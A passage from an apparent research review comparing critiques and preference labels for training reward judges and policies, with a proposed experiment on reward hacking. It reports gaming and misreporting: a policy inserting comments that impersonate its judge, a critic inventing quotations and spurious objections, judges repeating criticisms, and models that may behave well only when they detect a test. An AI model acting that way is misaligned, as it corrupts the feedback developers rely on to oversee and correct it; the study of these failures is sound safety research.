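All three methods made the judges' verdicts more accurate on most benchmarks. For their 7-billion-parameter judge, Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% on seven benchmarks, against 61.6% without the critique reward, but the seven scores they list for it average 63.4%. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a larger gain with a 30-billion-parameter judge, from 80.3% to 84.6% on two benchmarks. Each group then trained policies with its judges:

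| How the judge learned from reasons | Test of the policy | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human critiques | Wins when the two policies compete | 39.4% | 52.3% |
| Points shared with reviewers | Creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Points shared with reviewers | Hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| R-Align, 8B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6% | 59.7% |
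| R-Align, 14B judge | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Every row favours the judge that learned from reasons, although the difference on hard prompts could be chance. Language models graded the answers in the first three rows, which is a further limitation. In the first row, the lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as grader but less than 6 with two of the other three. Length doesn't explain that lead, because the policy trained with the better judge wrote shorter answers. The R-Align averages include some losses. With the 8B judge, the policy did better than its label-only counterpart on maths and coding but worse at following precise instructions, where it scored 26.9% against 30.3%. Both scores were below the 32.0% measured before training.

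The policies in the first row trained for only 100 steps, so it is also unclear how much of the advantage would remain under heavier optimization.

### How judges gamed the reward for reasons

Judges trained with a reward for good reasons also learned to exploit that reward. When Wang, Wang and colleagues scored critiques by how many of the reviewer's points they covered, the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could. Their final measure also penalized points the reviewer hadn't made, but late in long runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism. Its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse, so the researchers added a check for repetition to the instructions for the model that compared the critiques.

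Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. This supports the skeptics' point that a model can learn to write the right reasons without using them.

Rewarding judges for both their reasons and their verdicts improved both, which would be surprising if the two were unrelated. But none of the three groups ran the swap test, in which the judge would be rewarded for matching critiques of some other pair. Part of the gain might come from a more demanding training task. In R-Align, part might also come from a stronger model, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For most of the data, Gemini saw only the label and had to guess the reviewer's reasons. A judge trained on these explanations learns to give the kind of reasons Gemini favors, which may differ from the reviewer's.

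### Adding reasons to preference labels

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, left out the judge and added reasons to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\text{the policy's preference for the chosen response}) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, \text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

where $r$ is a written reason for the choice and $\gamma$ sets its weight. These are the two terms from the skeptics' argument, and a model could in principle reduce each separately.

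Just and colleagues also offer a theoretical case for reasons. Let $Z$ be the label, $S$ the prompt and both responses, $R$ the reason, $\theta$ the learned weights and $n$ the number of examples. They bound the gap between a model's average loss on training examples and on new ones:

$$\text{with reasons: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta\big)} \qquad \text{without: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S\mid Z)\big)}$$

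Here $\sigma$ limits how much the loss varies, and $I(\theta;Z)$ is the information the weights hold about the labels. $I(\theta;S\mid Z)$ is the other information the model absorbs from the texts, such as their lengths. The theorem assumes that a model trained with reasons absorbs at most $\delta$ of this. The last term, $\eta$, limits how much of the reason is unrelated to the label. Reasons therefore help if they keep the model from absorbing irrelevant details and add few irrelevant details themselves.

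The assumption about $\eta$ rules out most useful critiques. A label holds at most one bit, so a reason that meets the condition holds at most $1 + \eta$ bits. If $\eta$ is small, the reason contains little beyond which response won. "It should be 12 March, not 21 March" contains much more, and this measure counts the excess as irrelevant. The theorem also applies only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. A summarizer that prefers long summaries would have no gap if length and accuracy always went together.

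The experiments by Just and colleagues are more informative. They mostly used a model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote the reasons itself. On one dataset, the model trained with reasons needed 3,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons against the version it started from, while the model trained on labels alone needed 9,000. On UltraFeedback, a dataset where the preferred responses tend to be longer, adding more labels eventually made the label-only model worse, and the researchers suspect that it was exploiting length. Training with reasons shortened the average answer by 37% on UltraFeedback and by 82% on the other dataset. It also slightly improved accuracy on factual questions, which was 33.1% with reasons and 31.5% without them on UltraFeedback.

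When the researchers shuffled the reasons between pairs, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons against the model trained with matching reasons. A model trained on labels alone lost only about 60% of its comparisons against that same model. Shuffled reasons were therefore probably worse than no reasons, whereas swapped traces had helped in the maze experiment. The content of the reasons clearly mattered, although training a model to write irrelevant text may also just make it worse at answering.

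However, these reasons contained no new information about what people wanted. The model was told which response had won and made up an explanation, often that the response was concise. Even if the reviewers didn't care about conciseness, the model would still have learned it.

### A critic that argues before the judge

Developers can also train a critic to find faults while the policy learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with difficult maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model is the judge.) A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate condition, a critic read the solution and wrote a short objection, which the judge saw before deciding. The judge voted eight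 times. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of votes that supported the solution, and the critic's was $1-r$. The same model played solver and critic, and the judge never changed. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the policy kept most of its progress. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

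The researchers also let the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one, as in a preference label. The policy gamed this setup faster than it gamed the single-solution baseline, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing how labels and critiques affect reward hacking, since both used the same task. But the labels came from a language model. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so some of their stability may just reflect slower learning.

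Another experiment suggests that the arguments themselves mattered. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed accurate for longer with a critique than without one, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. Slower training is less likely to explain the benefit of the reply, because the conditions with and without it were both debates.

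However, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions late in training, even though the researchers had told it to, because objecting earned it more reward. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. It also invented quotations from the solution when it faced the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. They discuss related work on easier maths problems, in which Wells and colleagues found that the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections even as the solver's accuracy rose.

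Insincere critiques can still protect a training signal, as long as the judge can check them. Critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit over the baseline. This is a reason not to rely on a fixed set of reviewer critiques, since a critic that trains with the solver can respond to new tricks. Maths is also a favourable case for critiques, because a judge can check an objection to a calculation more easily than one about tone or emphasis.

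### Penalties written during training

Dynalize also responds to new forms of reward hacking, but with written rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside an ordinary reward model trained on preference labels. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a title and a description. A second model checks every output against the active penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward model's score. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

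Baldo and colleagues trained models for counselling and for creative writing. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks, each with its own scale.

| Training signal | Counselling: best, final | Creative writing: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, quality fell well below its peak while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, quality peaked higher and fell less.

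The researchers then tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 new labeled pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had none of the penalized habits and the rejected one had at least one. The policy gamed the new reward model too, mostly in new ways. Since the new labels targeted known faults, this counts against the idea that carefully chosen labels could replace written reasons. But the comparison wasn't equal, because the penalties changed throughout training and the labels changed only once. Fresh labels at regular intervals might have worked as well.

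### Gaps in written criteria

A penalty is a written criterion, and many developers now build most of the reward from such criteria, which they call a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ scores how well output $y$ meets criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A rubric can turn repeated critiques into a score, but the policy is then rewarded for satisfying the rubric as a judge reads it. If reviewers often write "the date is wrong", a developer might add the criterion "every date in the summary appears in the article". A summarizer could satisfy this by attaching 12 March to the wrong event, or by mentioning no dates. The original complaint would have covered the first of these, because the date would still be wrong.

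Shan and Shao describe this kind of reward hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria, when many other versions could express the same values. Their framework allows averaging the reward over several rubrics, which should help when a policy exploits an odd phrase in one of them. Averaging would not help with a fault that every rubric omits, and Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

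Preference labels may have an advantage over written explanations because a reviewer can reject a summary they find unpleasant without being able to say why, and a reward model may learn the pattern. This is why Baldo and colleagues kept the reward model as the main signal. Criteria that change as the policy improves can close some gaps, but Shan and Shao warn that updating the criteria and the policy together risks feedback loops and gradual drift in what the criteria mean.

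### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Acting on a correct criticism of the reward can make a model worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170 at the strongest penalty. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

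This can happen in the summary example. With RLHF's usual drift penalty, of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each summary by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose accuracy, length and confidence are jointly normal across the starting model's summaries, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is their sum weighted by $w$. Optimization then shifts their averages by $\Sigma w / \beta$. Let $\beta$ and all three variances be 1. Longer summaries tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.5). They also tend to be less confident (−0.5), because hedging takes words. Accuracy and confidence are uncorrelated.

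| Weights on accuracy, length and confidence | Accuracy | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 (length removed) | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 2, 1, 1 (more weight on accuracy) | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Removing the reward for length stops summaries from getting longer, but it also makes them less accurate and more confident than if the reward had stayed. The summaries are more confident, even though the weight on confidence is unchanged, because length had been limiting confidence.

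The effect therefore depends on what the critique says. Acting on "length does not matter" produces the second row, and acting on "the date is wrong" produces something like the third, where accuracy improves but summaries also get longer. In the example with seven goals, the remark about length and tone did the most to identify the right goal, but using it to change the reward is safe only if that removes every misleading feature. Removing length and confidence together would leave only accuracy, but a real reward model has many more misleading features, and reviewers won't name them all. Shortening answers doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. In Just and colleagues' experiments, answers got much shorter and factual accuracy rose slightly.

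Lamparth and colleagues also prove that even an evaluator who knows the true reward can't tell from scores on a fixed set of outputs whether a correction succeeded or shifted the problem elsewhere. In the summary example, the result depends on $\Sigma$, which describes the summaries the starting model writes, not the ones in the benchmark. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another. To tell whether a correction succeeded, developers have to examine what the trained policy writes and measure features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to do this.

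The same problem affects the studies of judges trained on reasons. Several checked whether answers got longer, but their main results don't show whether the policies became overconfident or more inclined to flatter. Dynalize is better able to catch such changes because it keeps searching the policy's outputs for new faults, although it can find only those that a language model can identify.

### Better scores and the policy's own goal

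In most of these methods, the policy being scored trains only on the scores, so reasons affect its weights only by changing which outputs score highly. Just and colleagues' method is an exception, and in the debate experiment the solver shared its weights with the critic. The gains are evidence that reasons can reduce reward hacking by correcting a faulty signal, but a policy can still learn an unintended goal from a correct signal.

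A better judge can make that less likely in some cases. Suppose the judge checks dates and ignores length. Some of the summarizer's attempts will be short and accurate, others long and wrong. Rewarding only the accurate ones separates accuracy from length, even if the two always went together in the reviewers' pairs. This works only for features that vary among the policy's attempts. In CoinRun, the reward was already perfect, but no attempt in training could reach the end of a level without reaching the coin.

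None of these studies ran a deconfounded test on its policies, and the closest evidence on the policies' goals is indirect. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started low but rose during training to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic, and by the end the solver ignored the instruction. This shows how strongly the reward shaped the solver's behaviour while a judge was scoring it, but it doesn't show what the solver would do when nothing depended on the score.

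The result from Baldo and colleagues' counselling model is less encouraging. Even with Dynalize, replies that began with "Okay" spread just as they had without it, until a penalty explicitly covered them. Any earlier penalties had not taught the policy to avoid stock openings in general. Training had lowered its score for particular habits but had never included an explanation of why they were bad.

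## What experiment would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from a study that trains some models on critiques and others on preference labels for the same outputs, then compares how often they reward hack or how they behave when the intended goal and its proxy lead to different actions. A limited search of preprints found no study that does this for a model that writes the outputs. In September 2026, Tayal and colleagues still considered it unclear when written feedback leads to better policies.

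*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison of three judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One was an ordinary reward model that outputs a score, another only named the better answer, and the third wrote a rationale before naming it. The researchers trained them on pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one wrong, and added a bias to some of the pairs. For the length bias, they had GPT-4o rephrase the correct solution and appended the result to the original, making it longer without adding information. For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions in plain language and wrong ones in formal mathematical language. The test pairs reversed the bias, so a judge that preferred longer or plainer answers would choose the wrong one.

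When every training pair had the bias, correctness and length were confounded, and the reversed pairs separated them. Once the bias affected more than 20% of training pairs (for format) or 33% (for length), the judge that wrote rationales did significantly better on reversed pairs than the judge that only named the better answer. The two judges did about equally well on unaltered pairs, so rationales helped specifically where the shortcut failed.

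This is encouraging for critiques, but the model wrote the rationales itself, and they contained no reviewer's reasons. The judge also wrote a rationale during the test, so it may have done better because it worked through the solutions then, not because training had changed its goal. Ye and colleagues report no repeat runs and no control with irrelevant text. Such a control matters because *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) found that training with some kinds of random word sequences, drawn from the vocabulary of real explanations, still improved a model's ratings of conversations compared with training on labels alone. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Ludan and colleagues, which found that training on explanations made models more robust to spurious correlations.

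Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, did train policies, but they compared critiques with scores, not preference labels. GPT-5-nano critiqued and scored each answer to a maths problem. One policy learned from the scores through GRPO. The other learned to write answers that would receive a given critique, and the researchers then prompted it with positive critiques. Accuracy was nearly the same (38.4% with scores, 38.7% with critiques), but GPT-5-nano gave the critique-trained policy lower scores. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of less reward hacking. That is plausible, but they didn't measure hacking, and the GRPO policy's higher scores may have come from harmless features that GPT-5-nano tends to score highly.

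### Six versions of the summarizer

A decisive experiment could use the summary example, with pairs of news summaries in which accuracy, length and confidence vary together. The worse summary in each training pair would have a wrong date or name. Wrong totals would appear only in the tests, to check whether the model has learned about accuracy in general.

The experiment would compare six versions of the training data, called arms:

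| Arm | What the model gets besides the labels | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing | The model would have learned the intended goal anyway |
| True critiques | "The date is wrong" | – |
| Shuffled critiques | A true critique of some other summary | Repeated talk of factual errors is enough |
| Irrelevant text | A passage about gardening, as long as the critique | Any extra text is enough |
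| Wrong-feature critiques | "This is too short" | Any sensible remark about the summary is enough |
| Extra pairs | More labels, on pairs that separate the features | Reviewers' time is better spent on critiques |

The four arms with text could all use the version of DPO that includes written reasons, so that only the text would differ between them. Just and colleagues, who introduced that version, came close to running four of the six arms, though they judged the results mainly by win rates. Besides shuffling the reasons, they reversed the meaning of some. The model trained on the original reasons won 87% of comparisons against the model trained on reversed ones and lost 10%.

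If every critique mentions a factual error, the model can learn that reviewers care about facts even from shuffled critiques, which describe the wrong summaries. So if shuffled critiques work as well as matching ones, the model may have learned from the topic alone, much as it might from documents about accuracy. The experiment therefore also needs the irrelevant text, which mentions neither accuracy nor any other feature of the summaries.

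The wrong-feature critiques would be true, because the worse summary is shorter in every pair. A reviewer could sincerely complain about its length. This arm resembles the game in which Lampinen and colleagues steered agents towards colour, shape or texture, and that game is a partial precedent for the whole design. The arm would also measure how much harm consistently misguided reviewers could do.

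The extra pairs test the objection that better-chosen labels could do the same job as critiques. If a critique takes three times as long as a label, annotators could label 30,000 extra pairs in the time it takes to write 10,000 critiques, or fewer once the time needed to build the pairs is counted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built such pairs by exaggerating a single feature of an answer, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, and labelling the altered answer as worse. Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties, to teach a reward model which differences don't matter. It also warns that editing one attribute can accidentally change others. Correcting a date might make a summary sound more confident, for instance, so researchers would have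 to check the edited pairs for such changes.

This comparison favours labels if the people building the pairs know which features to separate. To make it fairer, the researchers could add a fourth confounded feature, such as ending with a quotation, without telling the reviewers or the people building the pairs. A critique such as "the date was the only problem" would rule out the quotation, but pairs built to separate length and tone might not.

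### Which goal, and how much gaming

The first outcome would be which summary the model chooses in each pair of the deconfounded test. Half of the test pairs would be summaries of news articles and half of meeting minutes, which never appear in training. Other pairs would separate length from confidence to show which shortcut a model relies on more.

They would also test each model on ordinary pairs, because training on some text can damage a model's general abilities. When Luo and colleagues trained their base model to predict GPT-5-nano's fairly coarse critiques, its accuracy on maths fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. A summarizer that has become worse at reading articles might fail the deconfounded test without having learned the wrong goal.

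The second outcome is how often the model games a flawed reward in a new environment. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses tasks that each have a true reward and a flawed one. In one task, the true reward requires an answer within a word limit, but the flawed reward goes only to answers that exceed it, so every answer that earns the flawed reward is a hack.

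Transcripts of customer calls could create a similar conflict for the summarizer. The model must list the promises the company makes in each call, and there are always exactly three. The flawed reward is 1 for a list with at least five entries and 0 otherwise, and the prompt includes this rule. An accurate list has three entries and scores 0, so the gaming rate is the share of lists with five or more entries.

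After measuring this rate, the researchers would train every model with the flawed reward for the same number of steps and measure both outcomes again. The main reason for this stage is that the implanted belief in *Shallow Beliefs* looked secure until reinforcement learning began. Training would have to stop before every model games the task almost every time, because the arms could then no longer differ. A pilot could find the point at which the labels-only model games the task about half the time. Measuring several times during training would be better than measuring once, because Baldo and colleagues saw quality rise before it fell.

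Some copies should instead get further training with a correct reward, which can hide a wrong goal without removing it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, researchers trained models on maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, then continued training with the correct answer in random positions. Some models returned almost to normal on maths, but two of three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects.

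### Do the stated reasons predict the choices?

Suppose the summarizer rejects a summary and gives a wrong date as the reason. The researchers can correct only the date and offer the pair again. If the model still rejects the summary, the date probably didn't decide its choice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments like this to judge explanations of a model's behaviour. It also trains models to predict the results. Each model is shown its own earlier transcript and a claim about what a change would do, and is asked whether the claim is true. In the summary experiment, about half of the edits should change the model's choice, because if few did, a model could score well by always predicting "no change".

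Reading the model's reasons would be less reliable. In the experiment with option A, a language model judged that, on 66% of test questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option. The figure was only 19% under a stricter check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. Ye and colleagues found that more training made their judge's rationales more accurate but less consistent with its verdicts. An arm could therefore improve the model's explanations without making them a better guide to its behaviour.

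### What each view predicts

The table gives each view's predictions for the deconfounded test and for gaming after further training with the flawed reward. The skeptical columns assume that models learn only the wording of critiques.

| Arm | Correct summary chosen: critiques narrow the goal | Correct summary chosen: only wording | Gaming: critiques narrow the goal | Gaming: only wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
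| Labels only | Rarely | Rarely | High | High |
| True critiques | Usually | As with irrelevant text | Lower | As with irrelevant text |
| Shuffled critiques | Sometimes | As with irrelevant text | Slightly lower | As with irrelevant text |
| Irrelevant text | Rarely | Rarely, or slightly more often | High | High, or slightly lower |
| Wrong-feature critiques | Very rarely | As with irrelevant text | High | As with irrelevant text |
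| Extra pairs | Usually | Usually | Perhaps lower | Perhaps lower |

If the more moderate skeptical views are right, the summarizer would fail the check on its stated reasons, or true critiques would help with news but not with meeting minutes.

If true critiques raise the share of correct choices by less than 10 percentage points over irrelevant text, proponents should give up the claim that critiques narrow down the goal. The threshold is arbitrary, but the researchers should set one before they see any results. If true critiques beat irrelevant text but not shuffled critiques, proponents can still argue that content matters, but they should concede that commenting on particular outputs adds little. If models from different arms perform differently on the deconfounded test but game the flawed reward equally often after further training, proponents should drop the claim about reward hacking.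 If the extra pairs work as well for the same amount of reviewers' time, there is little practical reason to collect critiques, even if models do learn from their content.

Skeptics should concede if, compared with irrelevant text, true critiques shift the model's choices one way and wrong-feature critiques shift them the other way, for meeting minutes as well as news. All three arms would have the same labels and similar amounts of text, so only the content of the text could explain the difference. A lower gaming rate that survives further training would also refute the view that critiques have only a shallow effect.

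### Why the training run is the unit

A model trained twice on the same data can learn different goals, because chance affects the order of the examples and the outputs the model tries. The researchers therefore need several training runs per arm, and should count each run as one observation. Each run should also use a fresh sample of articles and critiques, or the result might hold for only one dataset.

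The permutation test that Jose and Stastny used for their main result shows how much evidence a few runs can provide. The number of ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five is

$$\binom{9}{4} = \frac{9!}{4!\,5!} = 126$$

and each is equally likely if the text makes no difference. The smallest attainable p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, however large the gap between the groups.

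| Runs in each group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

Going from four runs in one arm and five in the other to five in each doesn't lower the smallest possible p-value, because when the arms are the same size, the reverse result is always just as extreme and also counts toward the p-value. With three runs per arm, as in the odd-one-out game and the experiment with option A, this test can never give a p-value below 0.10.

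The summary experiment would compare true critiques with at least four other arms on two outcomes. A simple correction for eight comparisons multiplies each p-value by eight, so 0.008 becomes 0.06. With eight runs per arm, or 48 in total, the smallest possible corrected p-value would be about 0.001.

Testing each run on thousands of prompts doesn't solve the problem. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs in how often they choose the correct summary, $q$ the average rate, $R$ the number of runs and $m$ the number of prompts per run. The standard error of an arm's average is

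$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{R} + \frac{q(1-q)}{Rm}}$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. If $s$ is 0.15 and $q$ is 0.5, four runs with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. Using 10,000 prompts per run lowers it only to 7.5, while using 16 runs with 100 prompts each lowers it to 4.0. Treating the 40,000 answers from four runs of 10,000 prompts as independent would give 0.25 points, which is 30 times too small.

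A value of 0.15 for $s$ is realistic. After the further training with random answer positions, the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a standard deviation of 0.16 in how often the model's choice contradicted correct reasoning. The limited number of test questions would account for only about 0.04 of that.

Showing that critiques don't help takes more runs than showing that they do. With eight runs per arm and the same value of $s$, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between arms extends about 16 points either way, so critiques could have a useful effect even if the arms appear tied. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 19 runs per arm, so the whole experiment might need more than 100 runs to show convincingly that critiques don't help.

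### Evidence from inside the network

Internal evidence could help explain a result that behaviour leaves ambiguous. If the summarizer mentions dates but chooses long summaries, it may have failed to detect the wrong date, or it may have detected it and chosen by length anyway. These possibilities can be easier to tell apart with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a date is wrong, from the network's internal activity.

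Slocum and colleagues (2025), cited by Jose and Stastny, applied this approach to implanted beliefs and found that beliefs taught through synthetic documents often had internal representations similar to those of real knowledge. But when Jose and Stastny implanted a belief by much the same method, it failed to steer later training as they had hoped. A realistic internal representation may therefore be no better than a convincing answer at predicting how a model will generalize.

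Probes also show only that information is present. A pretrained model can probably detect many wrong dates before it sees any critiques, so a probe might succeed equally well in all six arms. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. Suppose a direction $u$ of length 1 in the activity $h$ represents the length of a summary. They can remove it by replacing $h$ with

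$$h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

and running the deconfounded test again. If the model now switches from the long summary to the correct one, length was probably driving its choice. If true critiques work as proponents hope, removing length should have little effect in that arm and a large effect in the labels-only arm.

This method also has limits. If the researchers find the direction using confounded summaries, it may represent confidence as well as length, and removing it would affect both. The network may also store length in several places, in which case removing one direction would change nothing. The researchers also have to suspect length before they can look for it, just as they do when building extra pairs.

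### What a clean result would leave open

The result might not hold for larger models. In the experiment with option A, size alone didn't predict which models would take the shortcut. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B on questions with randomly placed answers fell from 82% to 31%. A stronger summarizer might learn to prefer accuracy from labels alone, in which case critiques couldn't improve it. It could still learn subtler unintended goals, but the researchers would have to design new confounded features to test for them. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show a trend, but that trend might not continue in larger models.

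Real critiques would also be less reliable than the true critiques in the experiment. Luo and colleagues compared detailed reviews with vaguer comments written in the style of ordinary users. Average maths accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the vaguer comments than with the detailed reviews, but still 5.8 points higher than before training. This suggests that the model can tolerate some vagueness, but confidently wrong feedback is more dangerous. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in their input may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. A follow-up could replace 10%, 25% and 50% of the true critiques with wrong-feature ones to find out at what proportion the advantage disappears. Incomplete critiques need a separate test, in which reviewers never mention one of the things they care about.

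Models that can detect a test pose a harder problem. A short, correct summary next to a long one with an obvious mistake looks like a test, and a model could choose the correct one for that reason alone. Because critiques reveal what evaluators check, the arm with true critiques might do best on the test even if the model still favours length when it doesn't detect one. Researchers could reduce this risk by also studying ordinary requests in which accuracy happens to conflict with length or a confident tone. They could also repeat the test with a note that nobody will grade the answer, but a capable model may still treat it as a test.
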